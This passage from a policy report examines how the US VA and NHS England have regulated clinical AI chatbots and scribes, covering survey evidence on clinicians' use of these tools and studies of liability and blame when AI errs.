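If managers put a tool in the wrong category, it may not be held to the rules for its kind. VA's categories come from a memo by the Executive Office of the President, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the memo, agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses, including diagnosis and treatment, are high-impact.

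VA put its AI scribe in this category but left out the chatbots, though staff also used the chatbots to write notes. The scribe therefore needed testing, monitoring, an impact assessment and a way to collect feedback from users.

VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, which hospitals do not normally test before a doctor looks something up. If the comparison held, safeguards would seem excessive. Inspectors objected that chatbots compose new text. The comparison was also weak for looking things up, because at the time of the review neither chatbot could search the web and their information was out of date. VA has since turned on web search in one of them.

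VA could have made the better argument that the chatbot's output might not be the principal basis for a decision. After the January warning, an official told Nextgov that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*). But clinicians also make the decisions when they use the scribe, which VA did class as high-impact. The memo allows an agency to put a use in this category even when a human oversees it.

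Part of the difficulty is that the memo classifies uses of AI, and one chatbot has many uses. A doctor who uses it to draft a discharge summary might put a patient at risk, while a manager who uses it to draft a staff newsletter does not. VA's 2025 inventory listed 367 uses of AI, 215 of them high-impact, according to Nextgov. The inventory also had a label for uses that VA had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, and VA had given this label to none of the 367 uses. This suggests that VA had not formally excluded clinical use of its chatbots from the high-impact category.

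An agency also has an incentive to avoid classifying a popular tool as high-impact. The memo gave agencies a year to apply the safeguards to high-impact uses and requires them to stop any use that does not comply, unless the agency grants a waiver. Inspectors did not report that this incentive motivated VA.

The missing tests matter because a chatbot's errors depend partly on the prompt. A hospital can test a scribe with the manufacturer's standard instructions, but chatbot users write their own prompts. Inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, where a hallucination is invented content presented as fact. If uncorrected, 44% of these hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. VA offered tips on writing prompts but did not test the prompts that staff shared. The inspectors used one of the same chatbots to review their own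 evidence, but they standardised and evaluated their prompts and checked the results against the source material.

British and European rules leave a similar gap. Blease and colleagues explain that British device rules depend on the purpose a manufacturer claims, and most makers of general chatbots don't claim a medical one. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to use their professional judgement in applying its existing guidance. Doctors can therefore use a chatbot in consultations that has had less scrutiny than a product designed for medical use.

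European device law rules out ChatGPT for clinical reasoning, but administrative use can still be legal, as Petersson and colleagues point out. A doctor could do both in a single conversation, by asking ChatGPT to shorten a referral letter and then asking what might be wrong with the patient. Nothing on the screen would show her that the law treats the second request differently.

### Conflicting orders

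The federal memo also gave VA two instructions that were hard to reconcile. Agencies must remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back innovation, and they must manage the risks of AI in proportion to how serious they are. An agency can do both by dropping pointless steps and keeping useful ones, but the instructions conflict when someone has to decide whether a particular safeguard is pointless.

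VA's leaders told inspectors that they had put quick access to the chatbots ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. The inspectors agreed that this was consistent with the memo's order to cut bureaucracy, but thought it neglected the order to manage risk.

The memo allows agencies to delegate responsibility for risk, as VA had done, but only to "appropriate officials throughout the agency" and with sufficient guardrails. A doctor who uses a chatbot between patients is not clearly such an official. The memo also requires agencies to set clear expectations for how their workforce should use AI. VA had not defined which clinical uses were permissible, an omission that is hard to defend whether the priority is innovation or safety.

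VA gave its staff more encouragement than warning. A 2023 bulletin had cautioned that generative AI could seriously harm veterans' privacy and safety, but VA also promoted the chatbots for health care and gave staff instructions for writing clinical notes with them. Leaders had left out the safeguards, and staff who followed this advice were using authorised tools in a way VA promoted.

The case is good evidence of how leaders resolve conflicting orders, but weaker evidence of how clinicians do. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read documents, but did not report interviewing the doctors and nurses who wrote the prompts.

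When orders conflict, clinicians may tend to follow whichever one helps them finish their work. Suppose a chief executive tells doctors to use AI to cut their paperwork by a fifth, while the safety team tells them to compare every draft with the recording. A doctor who compares every draft misses the paperwork target, and her manager sees this in the monthly figures. If she skips the comparison, she meets the target and probably nobody notices. The hospital has made obeying the chief executive easier and more visible, without telling her to ignore the safety team.

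Between the January warning and the June report, VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety centre a place on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The VA Office of Inspector General then recommended that VA define which clinical uses of the chatbots it permits and who oversees them, consider giving the chatbots the scribe's safeguards, and train staff to report AI-related incidents. VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two fully.

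VA set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the first warning. The new guidance will cover testing, monitoring, training and penalties for inappropriate use. The National AI Institute and the chief AI office, which previously worked together informally, co-chair the group writing it. Making their collaboration formal should help, but VA will still need to say who decides when they disagree.

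### Do clear rules change what staff do?

In *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, Carter (2026) found that nurses who did not know their employer's rules on AI used it least, the opposite of what we would expect if unclear rules made staff use more AI. The survey covered 1,136 American nurses in June and early July 2026, 65% of whom had used generative AI for work in the past year. Forty-seven per cent said that their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, 32% said it had none, and 21% did not know.

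The table compares groups' odds of using AI after Carter adjusted for the other factors in the table and for differences such as role, age and experience. A figure above 1 means higher odds, and one below 1 means lower. The brackets give the plausible range.

| Comparison | Any use at work in the past year | More frequent clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace has a policy, compared with no policy | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.07) | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.28) |
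| Nurse doesn't know, compared with no policy | 0.62 (0.42 to 0.92) | 0.65 (0.47 to 0.90) |
| Each extra point of supervisor support, on a five-point scale | 1.42 (1.17 to 1.72) | 2.05 (1.75 to 2.40) |
| Each extra point of organisational support, on the same scale | 1.43 (1.18 to 1.72) | 1.60 (1.37 to 1.87) |
| Untrained but interested in training, compared with trained | 0.62 (0.40 to 0.94) | 0.94 (0.68 to 1.29) |
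| Untrained and not interested, compared with trained | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.26) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.36) |

If a nurse at a workplace without a policy had a 65% chance of using AI, a similar nurse who did not know whether a policy existed would have about a 54% chance. One extra point of supervisor support would raise the first nurse's chance to about 73%.

These associations do not show that uncertainty discourages nurses from using AI. A nurse who never uses AI has little reason to find out whether her workplace has a policy on it, while one who uses it often may ask her supervisor for help and come to see the supervisor as supportive. The training figures are especially hard to interpret because they combine whether nurses had received training with whether those without it wanted it. People who don't want to use AI are unlikely to want training in it.

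Before the adjustment, nurses whose workplace had a policy had almost twice the odds of using AI as those whose workplace had none, but afterwards there was no clear difference. Workplaces with policies probably also offer more training and support, possibly because of the policies. If the policies are the reason, adjusting for training and support removes part of their effect, so the survey doesn't show that policies make no difference.

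Some answers were also inconsistent. Forty of the 394 nurses who reported no use of AI at work in the past year also said they used it for clinical tasks at least weekly. Carter attributes this to the second question having no time limit, but anyone who now uses AI weekly must have used it in the past year. Some nurses may have misread a question or answered carelessly, and others may have had different tools in mind.

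The survey's most important limit for understanding bypassing is that it measured all AI use, approved or not. A nurse who used an approved chatbot as her supervisor had taught her counted the same as one who secretly used a banned app. Unclear rules could therefore reduce total use while making the remaining use less safe, and the survey would show only the reduction.

When a hospital clarifies its rules, recorded bypasses can rise even as unsupervised use falls, because staff can only bypass a rule that exists. Suppose 30 doctors use an unapproved chatbot at a hospital that has no rule on AI and no approval process for it, so none of them is bypassing a rule. The hospital then bans the chatbot, 20 of the doctors stop, and ten continue. The number of doctors bypassing the rules has risen from zero to ten, although the number using the chatbot has fallen by two-thirds. A hospital that clarifies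 its rules should therefore track unsupervised use as well as rule-breaking.

Clear rules may also increase the use of AI. British GPs whose employers had encouraged or trained them used it more, and some of the American hospitalists surveyed by Bagla and colleagues avoided it partly because their hospital had not endorsed it. A rule that allows staff to use a tool for letters, but requires them to check each one, could persuade cautious staff to start. Patients would benefit if the tool were useful and staff did the checks, but if staff approved letters without reading them, more patients would be exposed to the tool's errors.

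Ambiguity can also have benefits. The Israeli interviewees found the lack of rules confusing, but it let them experiment, and one radiologist said that feeling like part of the development team made the work more engaging. At VA, two staff members built the app for sharing prompts, and staff might have shared prompts less freely if they had needed permission for each one.

Experiments are most useful when someone collects the results, but Rader and Brownstein describe early adopters testing AI tools "in a vacuum". One Israeli manager required everyone to give feedback on the AI so the department could learn from each doctor's experience. The VA had a collection of shared prompts but no record of which ones produced errors, so a nurse choosing between two of them had little basis for the choice except a colleague's recommendation.

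Informal freedom may also end abruptly. Participants in the Singapore study expected managers to impose harsh restrictions if an AI tool went wrong before the hospital had proper governance. Staff who expect this have a reason not to report the first mistake, the one the hospital most needs to hear about.

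## Changing rules for AI scribes in England

Rules can also be unclear because they keep changing. Doctors had already started using AI scribes when NHS England first encouraged their use in April 2025. Two months later, it told organisations to stop using products that did not meet its standards. It published a list of suppliers in January 2026, and in July the MHRA decided that most ordinary scribes were not medical devices after all.

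### April 2025: encouragement with conditions

In an overview for executives and boards, NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* presents scribes as an important opportunity to improve care and productivity. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports that a companion document for IT leaders set out the conditions, including the safety and data checks described earlier.

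NHS England also thought a scribe that summarised consultations would probably count as a medical device, so the hospital or practice had to check its status. Class I, the lowest class, offers limited reassurance because, as the MHRA explains, only devices in Class IIa and above need a certificate from an outside body.

A GP could therefore use a scribe once her practice had done the checks. But a GP who had heard only that the NHS was backing the technology might not have known about the checks.

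### June 2025: an order to stop

In June Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS technology leaders. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that he ordered them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet NHS standards. He warned that the trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for a non-compliant product. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes him as writing that several such products were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and that suppliers were approaching NHS organisations directly.

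Scribes were still allowed. A hospital doctor whose trust had checked a compliant product could keep using it, but a GP who had signed up for one on her own had to stop or accept the legal risk.

Practices could not easily make such a scribe compliant. SSLMCs, a body representing local GPs, told practices that a scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class I status and a trained clinical safety officer to oversee each deployment. It also said that expecting every practice to appoint an officer was unrealistic. It advised practices to seek help from their integrated care board, the regional body that plans NHS services, but warned that many boards could not yet provide it consistently. Practices were still responsible for complying if they got no help.

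The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, advised GPs to pause their use of scribes unless they had done the safety and data checks, according to Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025). David Wrigley, deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee, wanted NHS England to do more of the checking. Even finding out whether a product was a registered medical device could be difficult. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of the scribes on sale to UK clinicians in November 2025, found that clinicians lacked support to verify suppliers' claims.

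NHS England's requirements stopped some projects. HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off* reports that one trust abandoned a planned trial of a large American supplier's scribe after people raised concerns about the requirements. General practice was harder to oversee. In November 2025, five months after the letter, NHS England was still working out which AI tools about 650 practices in the South East were using and whether they complied with guidance (NHS England, 2025).

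### What GPs were doing that autumn

*Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, May 2026) reports a survey of 598 GPs conducted between 11 September and 7 October 2025, about three months after the letter. Forty per cent of the GPs were using a scribe, and another 23% had used one and stopped. Current users turned it on for an average of 60% of their consultations.

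Derksen and colleagues' figure of 40% may be too high. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, found that only 14% were using an AI scribe. Use was growing quickly, but it is unlikely to have almost tripled in a month. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, and their sample had too many young and male doctors. Adjusting for sex and role raised their figure slightly, to 43%, so those differences do not explain the gap. GPs who liked scribes may have been more willing to answer. In the January 2026 survey by Blease and colleagues, about 24% of GPs used Heidi, the most popular scribe, which suggests that the true figure for all scribes in autumn 2025 was between 14% and 40%.

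Most users did not get their scribe through an official rollout. Of the 240 current users, who could give several reasons, 63% chose their scribe because a colleague recommended it, 26% because their practice had commissioned it and 13% because a regional health body had. At least 60% mentioned neither kind of commissioning.

Derksen and colleagues have good evidence that adoption was informal, but not that the 60% were using unauthorised "shadow AI". A practice may have approved a scribe that a colleague recommended, and the survey did not cover whether anyone had approved the product or completed the safety checks. Over half of current users had the scribe integrated into their computer system, which would be hard to do without the practice knowing.

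The survey also gives some idea of who adopted scribes. The table shows the percentage in each group who had ever used one.

| Group | Had used a scribe | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| GPs who train other GPs | 79% | 55% of those who don't |
| GPs who regularly do private work | 78% | 55% of those who do none |
| GPs working five or more half-day sessions a week | 67% | 45% of those working fewer |
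| Men | 68% | 56% of women |
| Trainees | 53% | 70% of partners |

These differences were similar after adjustment, except that the difference between trainees and partners was no longer clear. Busier GPs used scribes more, as we would expect if time pressure drives adoption, though doctors with more notes to write also benefit more from a scribe. The figure for trainers is more troubling because, if some of them used scribes without the required checks, their trainees could easily have learned that this was normal.

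Only 12 of the 136 former users (9%) cited an official request to stop, while 44 cited a lack of support from their practice and 38 cited legal worries. This probably understates the letter's effect. Former users had stopped an average of 6.6 months before the survey, so many had stopped before the June letter. The letter may also have made practices less supportive and doctors more worried about liability. But scribes were still common three months after it, and we can't tell how many of the remaining users had compliant products.

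### January 2026: a list of suppliers

On 16 January 2026, NHS England launched its self-certified registry with 19 suppliers and urged organisations to use it. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) cites a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. In that study, clinicians using a scribe spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter.

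NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* lists what a supplier needed to join: Class I device status, an assessment against the NHS's standard criteria for digital products, and evidence of benefit in the kind of NHS setting where it wanted to sell. The 19 listed suppliers were only about a fifth of those thought to be operating in the NHS, according to Patient Safety Learning. A doctor whose scribe was missing from the registry could not tell whether its maker had failed a requirement or hadn't applied.

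Being on the list did not mean that a product was approved. Two BMA leads, quoted in The Medical Republic's *NHS gives the go ahead to 19 AI scribes*, complained that nobody had evaluated the 19 products or shown that they were accurate in a busy clinic. In March, NHS England gave individual doctors clearer guidance, telling them to check that their own organisation had approved the product and to find out which rules applied.

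NHS England lets hospitals run pilots for up to four months but forbids using them to avoid compliance. In May, HSJ (2026) reported that scribes were already widely used in general practice, and in hospitals "under what providers are describing as pilots". Judging by that wording, some pilots may have been ordinary use, but HSJ gives no figures on how long they lasted.

HSJ also found that the MHRA had received only five reports about scribes in a year through its Yellow Card scheme, which collects safety concerns about medicines and devices. This is poor evidence that scribes were safe, because when HSJ checked, the scheme's website listed only three of the 23 suppliers then on the registry. Doctors could use a separate form to report the others, and the MHRA added the missing 20 after HSJ asked about them.

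By July, one region, NHS England Midlands, had gone beyond a list and chosen Heidi as its sole supplier, according to Robinson (2026) in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*. More than half of the current users in the autumn survey already used Heidi, so the region chose a tool that many doctors had already picked for themselves.

### July 2026: most scribes are not devices

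On 29 July 2026 the MHRA announced that a scribe is not a medical device if its manufacturer intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. NHS England revised its guidance the same day to match. These scribes no longer needed Class I status, but organisations still had to approve them and clinicians still had to check the notes they produced.

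The decision depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the instructions, labelling and promotional material, including websites and sales presentations.

Two of its worked examples involve summarising scribes with identical functions. The one sold as help with paperwork is not a device, but the one whose manufacturer claims it guides diagnosis is. A manufacturer could therefore take its product out of device regulation by rewriting its website, without changing any code.

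Whether a scribe counts as a medical device also depends on its functions. A scribe that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record is not a device, but one that analyses test results and suggests diagnoses is. If doctors are meant to rely on its output to decide on treatment, the MHRA would put it in Class IIa, which requires outside certification.

How a doctor uses a product does not normally change whether it counts as a medical device. In the autumn survey, 20 of the 216 current users who described what they did with their scribe mentioned clinical decisions, such as working out possible diagnoses. If the manufacturer never intended this use, the scribe would stay outside device regulation even though these GPs were using it for a medical purpose. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design against foreseeable misuse before they rely on warnings, but this guidance does not cover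 how to make non-device products safe.

The alternative would be to classify scribes by what they can do. That would catch more risky uses, but because the language models inside scribes can attempt almost any task, a strict capability test could classify every scribe, and perhaps every general chatbot, as a medical device.

### Clarity or weaker oversight?

Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, defended the guidance as an answer to NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians who had asked where the regulatory boundary was (Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*). His joint letter with NHS England to NHS leaders, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), presents the change as the clear, "risk-proportionate" approach that a national commission on AI regulation had recommended. The commission did not publish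 its report until 10 September, so NHS leaders could not read the recommendation in context when they received the letter. The industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the guidance.

The argument for proportionate rules is that a program that drafts a letter for a doctor to correct is less dangerous than one that diagnoses the patient. Applying medical device rules to both would take suppliers time and money, and could keep useful tools from doctors who would then look for their own.

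The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital physicians, objected that a scribe does more than record, because it selects what is important enough to include in the summary, and a doctor may then base a diagnosis or treatment on that summary. The College warned that similar products could face different rules because companies market them differently. It also expected responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts, and feared that a serious failure would bring much harsher restrictions later.

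The worry about marketing is justified, since the MHRA's own examples show it happening. The point about summaries is also strong, because leaving out a symptom can mislead a doctor as badly as suggesting the wrong disease, and Healthwatch England published its warning about errors in AI scribes' notes a month later (The Next Web).

How much oversight the change removed is less clear. Class I status never required an outside body to test a scribe's accuracy. But the manufacturer of a medical device has to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and the law no longer requires this for an ordinary scribe. That could matter if the same fault appeared in many hospitals and each saw only one case. NHS England still requires suppliers of any digital health product to verify its safety, and staff can still report problems through the national patient safety system.

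The Royal College of General Practitioners had wanted stricter rules than either version. It had told the commission that AI tools in general practice should be at least Class II by default (RCGP). Scribes would then have needed outside certification, which Class I did not require.

The shift in responsibility that the College describes had already begun in June 2025, when NHS England warned about liability. The July change leaves doctors and their employers with less help from a regulator in judging the product. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that this dismayed doctors and patient advocates, because doctors have no training in assessing the accuracy of such software.

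The MHRA's position also depends on clinicians reviewing the scribe's output, as they do in all five of the agency's examples of scribes that are not medical devices. If clinicians approve notes without reading them, the main reason for treating the scribe as low-risk no longer holds, though its legal status stays the same.

### What boards have to assure

In the joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA told boards and executive teams to confirm, among other things, that users review and approve a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care, and that they are trained in the scribe's limitations. The organisation also needs clear accountability for decisions based on the output, incident reporting that staff understand, and continuing checks on risks and benefits, including automation bias.

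Several items cover changes to a scribe after purchase. Boards must have a process for reviewing new functions that might turn the product into a medical device. Their contracts should let them monitor performance, audit compliance and deal with changes, including the supplier's updates to the AI model. The scribe should also connect to the patient record system.

This is a sensible list, but it leaves the hardest question to boards. NHS England and the MHRA ask for "clear lines of accountability" without saying who should be held responsible for an error that a doctor could not reasonably have spotted. Two neighbouring trusts could follow the letter and reach different answers, and a doctor who works at both would need to know each trust's answer.

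The letter was addressed to trusts, integrated care boards and NHS England's regional teams, but not to GP practices, even though the best figures on scribe use come from general practice. A small practice has no board like the one the letter describes, and the partner who would approve the scribe may be the one who wants to use it.

NHS England promised national help with introducing scribes, including a centre of excellence to spread lessons from trusts that have used them successfully. The help will start with hospital outpatient clinics.

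On 6 August 2026, eight days after the new guidance, HSSIB opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals, as HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reports. HSSIB will examine how scribes have contributed or could contribute to patient harm, what the safety risks are, and how people understand accountability for scribes' safety, locally and nationally. It will focus on adult acute care and expects to report in summer 2027. Its findings may not apply well to GPs, who often work without an on-site safety team.

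### Did the changing rules cause the use?

By June 2025, doctors were already widely using AI scribes that did not comply with the rules, which were still changing. NHS England had published its first guidance only weeks earlier and had no registry. Two of the problems with mandates described earlier occurred here. Bodies disagreed about which category scribes belonged in, and doctors received encouragement and warnings about using them at almost the same time.

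Nobody has shown that the changes led doctors to ignore the rules, and some GPs were using scribes before the first guidance appeared. Still, a GP who stopped using her scribe in June 2025 because it lacked Class I status might have learned a year later that it had never needed that status. She would then have reason to take the next order less seriously.

The rules also changed less than a reader of the headlines might think. Throughout the period, organisations had to assess a scribe's safety and its handling of patient data, and clinicians had to check its output, so a doctor who used a scribe without her practice's knowledge would have been bypassing oversight in both 2025 and 2026. The main reversal was over whether scribes counted as medical devices.

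Demand and marketing could explain much of the growth, and both would probably have been strong even if NHS England had published one clear rule and kept to it. Many GPs believed that scribes saved time, colleagues recommended them, and some users had responded to social media advertisements or direct approaches from suppliers.

A comparison with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland might help separate the causes, since NHS England's guidance, letter and registry do not apply there. If GPs in those countries took up unapproved scribes just as quickly, the changes in NHS England's rules would look less important. The autumn survey included only 58 GPs from the three countries combined, too few for a useful comparison, and none of them were asked whether their scribe was approved.

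## Who is blamed, and why staff stay silent about AI use

The change to England's device rules left doctors and their employers with more of the responsibility for an AI scribe's mistakes. Staff who expect to be blamed when AI goes wrong have a reason not to mention using it. Whether they are right to expect blame depends partly on the kind of responsibility they mean.

### Four kinds of responsibility

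A clinician owes each patient a duty of care, which means treating the patient as a reasonably careful colleague would. A hospital or clinic has a duty to govern, so it should choose suitable tools, train staff to use them, maintain them and watch for problems. A vendor should design its product safely, warn users of its limits and describe it truthfully. Legal liability concerns who has to pay, and a patient who sues must usually prove that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it and caused an injury as a result. A doctor who never reads her AI-drafted notes may therefore breach her duty of care every day without becoming liable, if no patient has been harmed.

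*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court opinion available on Justia, describes a missed diagnosis that shows how these responsibilities can fall to different parties. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a local clinic for heart screening in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a company whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. The software labelled his heart ultrasound measurements normal, and nobody interpreted the images themselves. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died about two weeks later, and a private autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

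The software applied fixed screening protocols and may not count as AI. But Mello and Guha (2024) found in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that courts do not seem to distinguish such software from AI.

Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned the clinic. The doctors had a duty of care, and the question was whether they should have looked further, given the family history. The clinic had a duty to govern which patients it put through the programme. The widow's own cardiology expert testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said he was not criticising HeartWise. But HeartWise also had a duty to describe its product truthfully, and its brochure said that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". In court the company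 called the product a screening programme that left medical decisions to the clinic.

The lower court had ruled for all the defendants without a trial. The supreme court upheld that ruling on the negligence claim against HeartWise, partly because the alleged mistakes concerned medical care, which was not HeartWise's job. It revived the claim that HeartWise had committed fraud in describing its programme. It also revived the negligence claim against the clinic and doctors, but only because nobody had properly put that claim before the lower court. It did not decide whether the doctors had been careless.

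Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. This fairly summarises part of the negligence ruling but leaves out the fraud claim.

### Do doctors take the blame for the machine?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's account, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them about a stuck valve.

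The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a bad outcome and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The law firm review HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes this problem in medical AI, where developers, data providers, hospitals and clinicians may all have contributed to an injury. The two problems can occur together. A patient who can't prove which part of the system failed may still be able to sue the doctor whose name is on the record.

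American law makes it fairly likely that health care providers will be blamed when an AI tool causes harm. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, in health care and elsewhere. Patients who sued developers struggled because they had to identify a specific design flaw, and a wrong output was not enough. Courts were also reluctant to treat software as a product, and federal clearance of a device can block some claims in state courts. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

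Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone applies to people with little control, so these decisions do not show that doctors are moral crumple zones. Sampson's doctors owned the clinic and had licensed the programme. Elish's idea would fit a large hospital much better, where a committee might have chosen the programme and a doctor with no say in the choice might have read the report. Mello and Guha describe no medical case in which a doctor was held responsible for a software error that she could not have caught.

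Some courts have also let claims against developers proceed. One upheld a claim that a confusing screen in drug-management software made physicians think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. Drug and Device Law Blog's *AI Enters the Exam Room* (2026) finds that courts have recently been more willing to treat software as a product, including in a decision on social media apps.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. The laws would hold vendors responsible, as well as hospitals that require staff to use a particular tool. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that much of how AI is developed and deployed is outside physicians' control. The AMA represents physicians, whom these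 laws would protect, but its point about control is sound. However, laws that protect only intended use might not cover a doctor who asked an AI scribe for a diagnosis, so she would have as much reason as before to hide it.

### What mock jurors decide

Since few real cases reach a verdict, researchers have asked the public to judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether AI was involved, whether it had spotted the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

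| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | About 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that, in the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI finding.

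The same research group then tested whether blame depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. In the 2026 study described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who wrongly overruled AI on a brain scan. Nearly 75% said he had failed in his duty of care if he looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand.

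In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge physicians who accept or reject AI advice, including advice to use non-standard treatment. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

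| Physician's decision | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted AI's advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected AI's advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted AI's advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.06 |
| Rejected AI's advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The journal prints the figure of 6.06 as 60.07, but this is an obvious misprint, and the corrected value is consistent with its other statistics. All three groups judged it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was non-standard, accepting and rejecting it were rated about equally reasonable. Following AI advice therefore looks less legally risky than many doctors fear, though the answers date from 2023 and 2024.

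The experiments suggest that mentioning AI can help or hurt a doctor. A record of an AI warning hurts her if she overruled it and it proved right. If she followed ordinary advice, mentioning the AI may help, and so may a record that she formed her own view first. But participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts argue and then deliberate. The experiments also did not test unapproved tools. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the AI was the hospital's own system and in routine use, and jurors might be much harsher on a doctor who followed a chatbot on her phone.

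### What colleagues and patients think

Doctors who use AI may worry about their colleagues' judgment long before they worry about a jury's. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three descriptions of a physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 if he used no AI, 4.99 if he used it to check his own decision, and 3.79 if he relied on it as his main tool for deciding.

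The same clinicians thought less of a colleague for using AI even though they considered it somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, and more useful if their institution had customised it. The experiment doesn't measure how large this effect is in practice, where people who know a colleague's work have more to go on than one paragraph. The participants were volunteers from one health system, which invited about 4,000 clinicians in August 2024, and attitudes may have softened since then as AI became more common.

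Patients also seem to think less of physicians who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, physicians received an average competence rating of 3.85 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.71 when they used it for administration and 3.58 when they used it for treatment. People were also less willing to make an appointment with physicians who used AI. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, an October 2026 experiment with 1,030 people, compared advertisements in which family doctors said that they used AI or that they never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, and the effect was stronger among younger participants.

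Some staff stay silent for reasons unrelated to these penalties. Three ophthalmologists interviewed for *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support* said their patients did not know about the AI because it ran in the background. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools were his own business, while another wanted to know about the AI. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* thought openness about AI would build trust. They may be right about patients they already know, but the experiments tested first impressions of strangers.

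### What clinicians in Jordan fear

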